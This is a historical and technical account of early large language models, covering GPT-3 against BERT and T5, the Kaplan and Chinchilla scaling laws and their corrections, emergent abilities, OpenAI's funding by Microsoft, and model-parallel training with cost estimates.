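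GPT-3 still trailed the best fine-tuned models on the usual benchmarks of the time. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, against 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-3 beat specially trained models on some tasks but not on SuperGLUE. A company with one problem to solve and a few thousand labelled examples was better off fine-tuning a much smaller model.

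GPT-3's results look better if labels are expensive. BERT needed 125,000 labelled examples to reach its SuperGLUE score, and GPT-3 beat that score with fewer than eight per task. Benchmark scores didn't reflect this saving because the benchmarks supplied the labels for free.

### The octopus

Many linguists had a deeper objection, which applied to BERT as much as to GPT. They argued that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean. In 2020 Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, illustrated this with a story. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never been on land, but over time it learns to predict one person's replies very well. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It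 handles small talk well. Then the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can only send back something that resembles earlier replies.

The argument behind the story is that meaning relates words to something outside language, such as objects or a speaker's intentions, so a system trained on text alone has only one side of that relation, and more text cannot supply the other. *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael's long critical reply, says the dispute went back to a blog post and a Twitter argument in 2018. It also says that Bender and Koller's paper won an award at ACL, the field's main conference, so the field clearly did not regard the argument as a fringe view.

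The argument that text can never yield meaning is weakest when it moves from meaning to behaviour. People who write about bears and sticks mention what bears do and what sticks are good for, and a predictor that exploits these regularities may give usable advice whether or not it understands a word. Only experiments can settle how far that goes. GPT-3's record was mixed. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in machines, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2 had been close to useless at it and that GPT-3 was about two-thirds good. The argument doesn't rule out that improvement, but it gives no reason to expect it. For forecasting a product like ChatGPT, the rate of improvement mattered more than this argument. Bender still considered the chatbot approach a dead end in 2025.

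### Somebody else's model

GPT-3 made many doubters less sure. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave it logic questions to show colleagues that it was a party trick, but had to admit that it was more than that. Christopher Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on problems his recent doctoral students had worked on, and estimated that he could use it to redo five years of a student's work in a month.

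Even researchers who were impressed by GPT-3 found it hard to adopt, because OpenAI published neither its code nor its parameters. They could use it only through a paid API and could not inspect or retrain it. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, remembered colleagues frowning on papers that were mainly about GPT-3, partly because its makers did not come from the NLP community. Some dismissed such work as "API science". Rogers considered building a new benchmark for GPT-3 but saw little point, since the result would amount to free product testing. The complaints were fair, because an outsider cannot reproduce an experiment on a model that its owner may change or withdraw. Academics therefore had professional reasons to avoid GPT-3, even though it was the most capable system available.

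The split lasted almost until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed the field in May and June of that year. Respondents divided almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language, and again on whether solving the field's problems requires building in linguistic structure. When asked to guess how others had answered, they greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems, perhaps because the enthusiasts were louder.

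### Was it a mistake?

Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) ran a fair test of the rival designs in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They trained the models with the same compute on the same text, then used them in both of the ways people cared about. The models had about 5 billion parameters, or 11 billion if they also had an encoder, and were trained on 168 billion tokens of web text. The comparison left out encoder-only models like BERT, which can return only as many tokens as they receive and so are poorly suited to open-ended prompts.

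Wang and colleagues first tested models straight after pretraining, setting the tasks by prompt alone. The GPT design, a decoder-only model, did best, averaging 44.2 percent on one collection of tests, against 39.9 for an encoder-decoder and 32.9 for guessing. They left out models trained on missing words, which can't usefully answer prompts without further training. They then fine-tuned all the models on a large mixture of tasks written as prompts and tested them on tasks outside the mixture. This time the encoder-decoder trained on missing words, essentially a T5, came first, and the decoder-only models fell behind.

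The evidence for the GPT design is weaker than its average score suggests. Its lead came largely from a few tests, especially LAMBADA, which measures next-word prediction, the task GPT models are trained on. On a second collection of tests, none of the models that had only been pretrained did much better than guessing. The models compared also had only 5 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

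Even so, the study supports the researchers who chose BERT and T5. They had labelled data and planned to fine-tune, and the designs they chose were better for that in 2018 and still in 2022. OpenAI's choice suited a different use, in which one model answers whatever a user types, at any length. Hardly anyone could use a model that way before 2020, because no model was good enough.

The more serious misjudgement was to underestimate the effect of size. Bowman, who checked the results teams submitted to a benchmark leaderboard, noticed that improvements increasingly came from scaling up old or simple ideas. Yet he recalled a background assumption that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. Devlin and colleagues had already reported evidence to the contrary in the original BERT paper, where larger models did better on every task they checked, including one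 with only 3,600 labelled examples.

Picking one design did not rule out the other, either. Wang and colleagues turned a decoder trained on missing words into a GPT-style one by changing its attention mask and continuing the training, which took 105 billion tokens instead of the 168 billion needed from scratch. The same method failed when they started from the decoder half of an encoder-decoder, so T5 would not have converted so easily. But Google had known how to build a decoder-only language model since January 2018. When GPT-3 appeared, the largest comparable model anyone had published was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-3.

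## Scaling laws: the 2020 formula, its 2022 correction and their use in arguing for investment

Evidence that bigger models would keep improving was public six months before GPT-1 appeared. In December 2017, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu, reported that a neural network's error falls along a predictable curve as its training data grows. The researchers took leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into subsets, each about twice as big as the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. The experiments took the equivalent of one graphics chip running for about 50 years.

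In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = k × m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples, and k and b are constants fitted to the measurements. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage, which depends on b. The team measured a b of about 0.31 for classifying images and 0.066 for predicting the next word. Halving the error therefore takes about nine times as much data for images, but about 36,000 times as much for words. Most theoretical work gave a b of 0.5 (the rate at which an estimate of a coin's bias improves with more flips) or 1, and nobody could explain the smaller measured values.

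Changing the architecture moved the curve without making it steeper. For word prediction, LSTMs and a quite different recurrent network had almost the same b. Hestness and colleagues therefore saw adding data and computation as a less risky way to make progress than searching for better architectures, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany". They also suggested using the curves to estimate in advance how much computing a target accuracy would need. This was already an argument for planned investment, though none of their language models was a transformer. One of the few earlier measurements they cited came from a 2016 Baidu paper on speech recognition, whose first author, Dario Amodei, later guided the scaling work at OpenAI.

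### OpenAI's three power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the same kind of curve for transformers. In January 2020 they reported on models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained at OpenAI on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of GPT-2's web pages. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C:

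L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C in the third formula is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each formula applies only when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The first, for instance, assumes as much text and training time as the model can use.

The exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5 percent, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11 percent. But by the first formula, the step from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion was large enough to lower the loss from 2.30 to 1.60, which halves the perplexity from about ten to about five.

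The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A wide 6-layer network came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer network like GPT-2.

Kaplan and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed compute budget. At six operations per parameter per token, training costs

C = 6ND

so a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. Ten times the compute should go into a model 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times as much text. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so it paid to train a very large model and stop well before it had finished improving. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Hestness and colleagues had found the reverse, with the best model size growing more slowly than the data, but they had looked for the model that fits a given dataset best,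 whatever the compute.

The OpenAI team knew that its formulas could not hold forever, because they contradict one another at large scale. If data grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, the loss falls roughly as C^−0.03 by the data formula but as C^−0.05 by the compute formula. The team estimated that the two would cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and called that point many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

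### Chinchilla

In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, reported that the 2020 advice on model size was wrong. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

They began by training each size of model for four different lengths of time and finding which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. For the next method they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the losses for one budget form a valley, since a model can be too small to capture much of the text or so large that the budget runs out after too few tokens. The bottom of the valley marks the best size. Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses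 of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite text.

Replacing D with C/(6N) in this formula and minimising the loss over N gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. All three methods gave exponents close to one half.

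| Estimate | Model size grows as | Tokens grow as | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4 times the size, 1.9 times the tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest losses across runs | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 times the size, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 times the size, 3.2 times the tokens |
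| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 times the size, 3.5 times the tokens |

DeepMind tested the 2022 correction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, against 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. It did worse than Gopher in only four subjects. Its score also beat the 63.4 percent that forecasts collected in 2021 had given as the best result for June 2023. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another large test collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4.

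The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and with over four times as much training text it was more likely to have seen some of the test material. A smaller experiment gives more convincing evidence about the best model size. For 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 formula gives a best size of 4.7 billion parameters, and DeepMind's first method gives 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained a model of roughly each size with the same settings, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

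### GPT-3 with 51 billion parameters

Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and this ratio became the usual rule of thumb. It is easy to apply to GPT-3's budget of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. If D = 20N, then

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(3.14 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁰

GPT-3's compute budget would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters, trained on about 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's estimates, training a model of GPT-3's size in the right proportions would have taken roughly 4 trillion tokens and at least twelve times the compute.

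OpenAI made GPT-3 smaller than its own researchers' formula implied. For GPT-3's computing budget, the 2020 formula gives a model of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, which is the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model. Other developers built larger models but still trained them on close to the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3. The largest model on DeepMind's list had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

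A 51-billion-parameter GPT-3 would also have been cheaper to use, because it would have needed less than a third of the computation for each token it wrote. For a product with many users, that saving can matter more than the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers now train many models on far more to make them small and cheap to run.

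DeepMind's correction probably came too late to affect the pretraining of the first ChatGPT, though OpenAI could have made the same discovery on its own. OpenAI finished training the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, about when the Chinchilla results came out.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and the 2020 formula to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models and treated losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs, although the rate had not yet come down much. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training runs look less effective than they could be.

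Two studies in 2024 found other main causes for the discrepancy between the 2020 and 2022 formulas. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) pointed to how OpenAI's researchers had counted parameters. The OpenAI team had left out the embeddings, chiefly the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a vector, because this made their trends cleaner. Embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters in a model as big as GPT-3, but about half of them in a model with 20 million.

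To measure the effect of leaving embeddings out of the parameter count, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to simulate models in the size range OpenAI had studied. Without embeddings, the exponent for the best model size came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula they used, although the formula itself implies about 0.5. They also trained five very small models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

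Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took a more laborious route, with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected one suspected flaw after another. These are the exponents on one of their two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
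| Also counting the computation in the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

The series starts above 0.73 because OpenAI's headline figure included a correction for batch size. Without it, the figure was 0.88. The warm-up was a problem because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model, and some of the smallest models should have finished training before it ended. The last step matters most for DeepMind's explanation because the exponent reached 0.50 without any lowering of the learning rate.

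Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted, while in Porian and colleagues' experiments a similar counting error explains a little over a third of it. The flaws all distorted the results for small models most. An error that shrinks as models grow tilts the fitted line, which makes its predictions less accurate the further it is extended. The largest model in OpenAI's 2020 study had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

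### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

At Chinchilla's scale, the fitted formula in DeepMind's paper implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods implied about 20, the ratio the team had used.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to find out why. They worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and had no access to DeepMind's measurements. They recovered about 240 training runs from a published graph instead, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Their new fit was

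L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

After the correction, the two exponents are almost equal, and the formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. One of the lead authors confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. The same mistake explained why the original paper gave a suspiciously narrow range for one exponent, between 0.454 and 0.455. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had done perhaps 500. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published formula made the fit even worse.

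The refit changed the formula but strengthened the practical advice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15 percent from a standard calculation, but showed that the ratio stays near 20 training tokens per parameter whichever counts are used. The statistical argument continues, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in the method that estimates the lowest point of each loss curve.

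For a fixed compute budget, loss changes little near the best model size. The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3's actual balance of model size and training data, and 1.99 for the 51-billion-parameter version. The absolute values depend on DeepMind's text and tokenizer, but the small difference suggests that GPT-3's balance did little harm to its quality. Such mistakes matter more as compute budgets grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2023 the correction was equivalent to having 3.7 times the compute.

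### Did the laws unlock the money?

According to one popular account of these years, scaling laws persuaded investors to pay for large models. The logic is sound, because a company takes less risk in paying for a large training run if it can forecast the result from small, cheap ones.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) later wrote that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. All of them worked at Anthropic, another AI developer, and they included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who had worked on the OpenAI study. They described a change from "artisanal trial-and-error" to engineering, in which a developer can calculate the resources a result will require and weigh the cost against its usefulness. This is good evidence of how insiders understood the laws in February 2022, but it doesn't show that the laws had persuaded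 any investor two years earlier. Later papers that repeat the point, such as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), cite Ganguli and colleagues for it, so they add no independent support.

Microsoft committed its first billion dollars to OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the scaling paper came out, so the paper's publication could not have prompted that investment. OpenAI may have shown Microsoft early results in private, since research usually starts long before publication. It could also point to GPT-2, which had come out that February in four sizes, with the larger ones doing better. Baidu had already published a scaling formula by then.

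In January 2020, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they expected larger models to "continue to perform better", and they recommended more work on splitting a model across many chips. They made no claims about financial returns. An investor would also have needed reason to believe that lower loss would lead to something customers would pay for, and the formulas don't predict that.

There is a stronger case that the laws influenced how OpenAI spent money it already had. Porian and colleagues say that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. A developer can also use such a law to check that a very expensive run is on course. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said that shortly after it began training GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company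 said it did this work because tuning a model of that size by trial and error would be too expensive.

On this evidence, the laws probably made it easier to justify each larger model after 2020, but they didn't start the spending.

### Which abilities appear

A forecast of the loss predicts average performance over a great deal of text. Adding two numbers, or writing a working program, is a tiny part of that average. Kaplan and colleagues warned of this in their paper, comparing the loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly even though its growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

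Arithmetic in the GPT-3 family is the standard example of a skill that jumps with model size. According to Ganguli and colleagues, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent right, and the full GPT-3 got 80 percent. Gopher's scores on MMLU show a similar jump. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 percent.

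In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't. They argued that, by this definition, extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and the test counts only fully correct answers, the score is p³. As p rises from 0.20 to 0.43 to 0.93, the score rises from 0.8 percent to 8 percent to 80 percent. These values of p are invented to match the pattern, but they show that steady improvement on each digit can produce a sudden jump in the test score.

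The problem is worse when there are few models to compare. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) re-examined abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, using many more models. The scores followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the researchers could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to forecast where the scores would rise steeply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports similar findings from other work that such abilities are harder to predict than others, but not completely unpredictable.

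Nobody had those forecasts while GPT-3 was being planned, and they would have helped only with abilities that somebody had thought to test. Users found other abilities by trying different prompts. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, discovered that with the right prompts they could get the game to talk about any subject.

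## Who paid for the models, and what computers they ran on, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders announced $1 billion in commitments, but it received far less. OpenAI later put the donations at under $45 million from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and more than $90 million from everyone else. Many of the details are public only because Musk sued OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the case ended in 2026 with a verdict for OpenAI. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the exhibits, described them as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims, and OpenAI's pleadings are no more neutral.

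### Donations and discounted servers

Tax returns are a more reliable source. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* shows that OpenAI's expenses rose from $11.2 million in 2016 to $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. The 2018 return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists $30.6 million for cloud computing, about twice what OpenAI spent on pay and benefits.

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, gave a different date in court, testifying that computing cost roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is more than OpenAI's total expenses that year, more than half of which went to pay. Brockman may have meant 2018, or counted discounted computing at its full price. Amazon had supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million, and Microsoft won OpenAI over in 2016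 with what Sam Altman, another founder, called a $50 million "compute donation" spread over three years.

OpenAI came to want more computing power while training a program to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI (2025) told the court that adding computing power to a general learning algorithm kept improving the results, seemingly without limit. In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips. Microsoft's cloud executives decided the deal would lose too much money, and OpenAI rented from Google instead. The next month Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote in an email OpenAI has since published that spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially every year. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

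Before GPT-1, and well before the scaling laws were published, OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars a year. They disagreed about who should control the money. Musk wanted to run a new for-profit company or fold OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's first billion

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which would take investors' money under the control of the nonprofit's board. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures were among the first to invest. Most of the roughly 100 staff moved to the new company, so the nonprofit's tax returns are no longer a good guide to OpenAI's spending, which was starting to rise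 quickly. They show only $3.3 million of expenses for 2019.

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. Altman told Fortune (2019) that the investment was cash rather than cloud credits, though the difference was limited because OpenAI now had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, the cloud revenue would far exceed Microsoft's capped return on the investment. She found the cap neither very constraining nor very altruistic, because it was larger than 90 percent of public companies. Microsoft accounted for 85 percent of OpenAI's capital at the time, which also gave it an effective veto over major decisions.

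Microsoft had turned OpenAI down less than two years earlier. One reason it changed its mind appears in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, a June 2019 email exchange between Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its technology chief (Nadella and Scott, 2019). They discussed how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google. Microsoft had taken about six months to copy the larger BERT, even with Google's design to follow, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella later testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives.

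In May 2020 Microsoft announced a computer it had built exclusively for OpenAI. It had 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips, with a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each graphics-chip server. Microsoft's own comparison with the official list placed it among the world's five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers. OpenAI described GPT-3 the same month, so it had trained the model before the announcement.

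Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI but did not disclose this until January 2023. At one point it had supplied 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company, according to trial testimony reported by GeekWire. By April 2022 it was preparing to invest another $10 billion, in a deal that closed after ChatGPT came out. Nadella wrote in an email described by GeekWire that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. OpenAI was now under commercial pressure. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, recorded that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, which Altman said Microsoft needed to see before investing again.

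### Why GPT-3 could not fit on one chip

The V100, the Nvidia chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, had at most 32 gigabytes of memory. Its successor, the A100, arrived in May 2020 with 40. At half precision, which stores each number in two bytes, GPT-3's parameters alone take

175 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 350 GB

That is eleven V100s just to hold the finished model. Training takes far more. In the usual recipe, each parameter also needs a two-byte gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), a more precise four-byte copy, and two four-byte running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each adjustment:

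2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter

175 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 2,800 GB

This would fill 88 V100s before they stored any of the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Even with unlimited memory, a single V100 would have needed about 400 years to train GPT-3 at the speed a later Google study estimated for its training, 24.6 trillion operations per second.

### Splitting layers, matrices and optimiser memory

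The simplest way to use many chips is to give each one a complete copy of the model and a different share of the text, then average the corrections they compute. This method, called data parallelism, shortens training but does not reduce the memory each chip needs.

A model that is too big for one chip can be cut between layers. GPT-3's 96 layers could, for instance, go to eight groups of chips with twelve layers each. But the second group can't start until the first has finished, so with one batch of text at a time, seven of the eight groups are always idle. GPipe, a method that Google researchers published in 2018, cuts the batch into smaller pieces and sends them through one after another. With p groups and m pieces, the idle share is

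(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

For eight groups, that falls from 88 percent with one piece to 18 percent with 32.

Megatron-LM, which Nvidia published in September 2019, cuts inside the layers. The small network in each transformer layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B. If one chip takes the left half of A's columns and the top half of B's rows, and another chip takes the rest, then

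f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each chip can compute its own term without data from the other, and the chips communicate only to add the two terms. Attention is even easier to divide because its heads are already independent. In GPT-3, the matrix A has 12,288 × 49,152 entries, which take up 1.2 gigabytes at half precision. If it were split across eight chips, each would hold about 150 megabytes. The chips have to exchange results in every layer, so the method works best inside a single server, where connections are fastest. Nvidia used it to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s, and each chip ran at 76 percent of the speed it reached alone. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues split the model both across layers and within matrices.

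ZeRO, from a Microsoft team in October 2019, saves memory in data parallelism, where every chip normally stores the same gradients and optimiser numbers. It stores a different share on each chip, and the chips send one another what they need. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 7.5 billion parameters normally takes 120 gigabytes on each chip. Dividing only the optimiser's 12 bytes among 64 chips reduces this to 31.4 gigabytes, just within a V100's limit. Dividing all 16 bytes reduces it to 1.9 gigabytes but requires about 50 percent more communication. Microsoft put ZeRO in DeepSpeed, a free software library, and said in May 2020 that the library let people train models more than 15 times larger on the same machines.

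Half precision also made the arithmetic faster, since the V100 had special circuits that could multiply half-precision numbers about eight times as fast as ordinary four-byte ones. But half precision rounds more coarsely. Between 1 and 2, half-precision numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding a correction of 0.0001 to a parameter of 1 leaves it unchanged, however often the training repeats it. The four-byte copy accumulates these small corrections. Researchers at Baidu and Nvidia had published this method in 2017.

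Nearly all of this engineering was public before GPT-3. A rival with enough chips didn't have to discover how to split a model across them, but it still needed people who could keep thousands of chips working together for weeks.

### What a training run cost

None of the developers published the cost of the four runs below. The cost column is estimated at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, roughly what a cloud customer might have paid for a V100 with and without a long-term discount. The same range is used for every chip, even though chip prices differed.

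| Model | FLOP | Chips | Duration | Chip-hours | Cost (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI, 2018) | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 8 graphics chips | 1 month | 5,800 | $9,000–17,000 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10,000 V100s (estimate) | 15 days (estimate) | 3.6 million (estimate) | $5–11 million |
| OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) | 3 × 10²³ (estimate) | 992 A100s | About 33 days of running time | 0.8 million | $1.2–2.4 million |
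| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, then half as many | 50 days, then 14 | 8.4 million | $13–25 million |

The chip count for GPT-3 comes from a 2021 study led by David Patterson at Google. OpenAI said only that it had used part of a Microsoft cluster, so the real run may have used fewer chips for longer, which would leave the cost about the same. OpenAI told the court that GPT-3 took over 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1, but the total it published for GPT-1 in 2018 implies a ratio of about 3,800.

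OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, needed less than a quarter of the chip-hours that GPT-3 did for a model of the same size. Meta used A100 chips, which had 2.5 times the top speed of the V100s used for GPT-3. It also ran them at 47 percent of their top speed, compared with an estimate of about 20 percent for GPT-3. Better chips and better use of them contributed about equally to the higher speed.

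These costs are for one successful run each and exclude salaries, smaller test models, abandoned attempts and data preparation. Meta's team restarted OPT-175B's training by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures, and estimated that experiments and downtime roughly doubled the total cost. Judging by OpenAI's 2018 accounts, staff can cost half as much as computing. A sensible minimum budget seems to be two or three times the cost of the final run, and a laboratory still working out what to build will spend more.

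### Could Google have paid for GPT-3?

Google could easily have afforded to train GPT-3. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent about $26 billion on research and development in 2019, and GPT-3's final run would have cost less than 0.05 percent of that. Google also designed its own AI chips, and Fortune (2019) pointed out that laboratories inside cloud companies didn't have to pay market rates for server time. Google's largest T5 model, from October 2019, had already used about a tenth as much compute as GPT-3.

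David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and then worked on language models at Google, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Google's researchers each had credits to spend on chips, so anyone who wanted a giant run had to persuade many colleagues to give up their own work. OpenAI's leaders, he said, could assign most of their computers to one project. This explanation is one person's recollection, but it fits the spending. It also fits the previous years' research, in which BERT and T5 gave Google good reason to think that its many smaller projects were succeeding.

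OpenAI's cloud bill for 2018 was three to six times the estimated cost of GPT-3's final training run, so even as a nonprofit it could have rented the chips for that run by giving up much of its other research. Money was still a constraint, because the nonprofit could hardly have gone on to bigger models or persuaded a cloud company to build it a machine. Microsoft's experience suggests that money wasn't enough, since the company had plenty and still struggled to copy BERT.

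Google eventually concentrated its chips on one language model, PaLM, which used eight times as much compute as GPT-3. It announced PaLM in April 2022, nearly two years after OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 what a large training run could produce.

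## Rival models of 2020 to 2022: independent discovery or copying?

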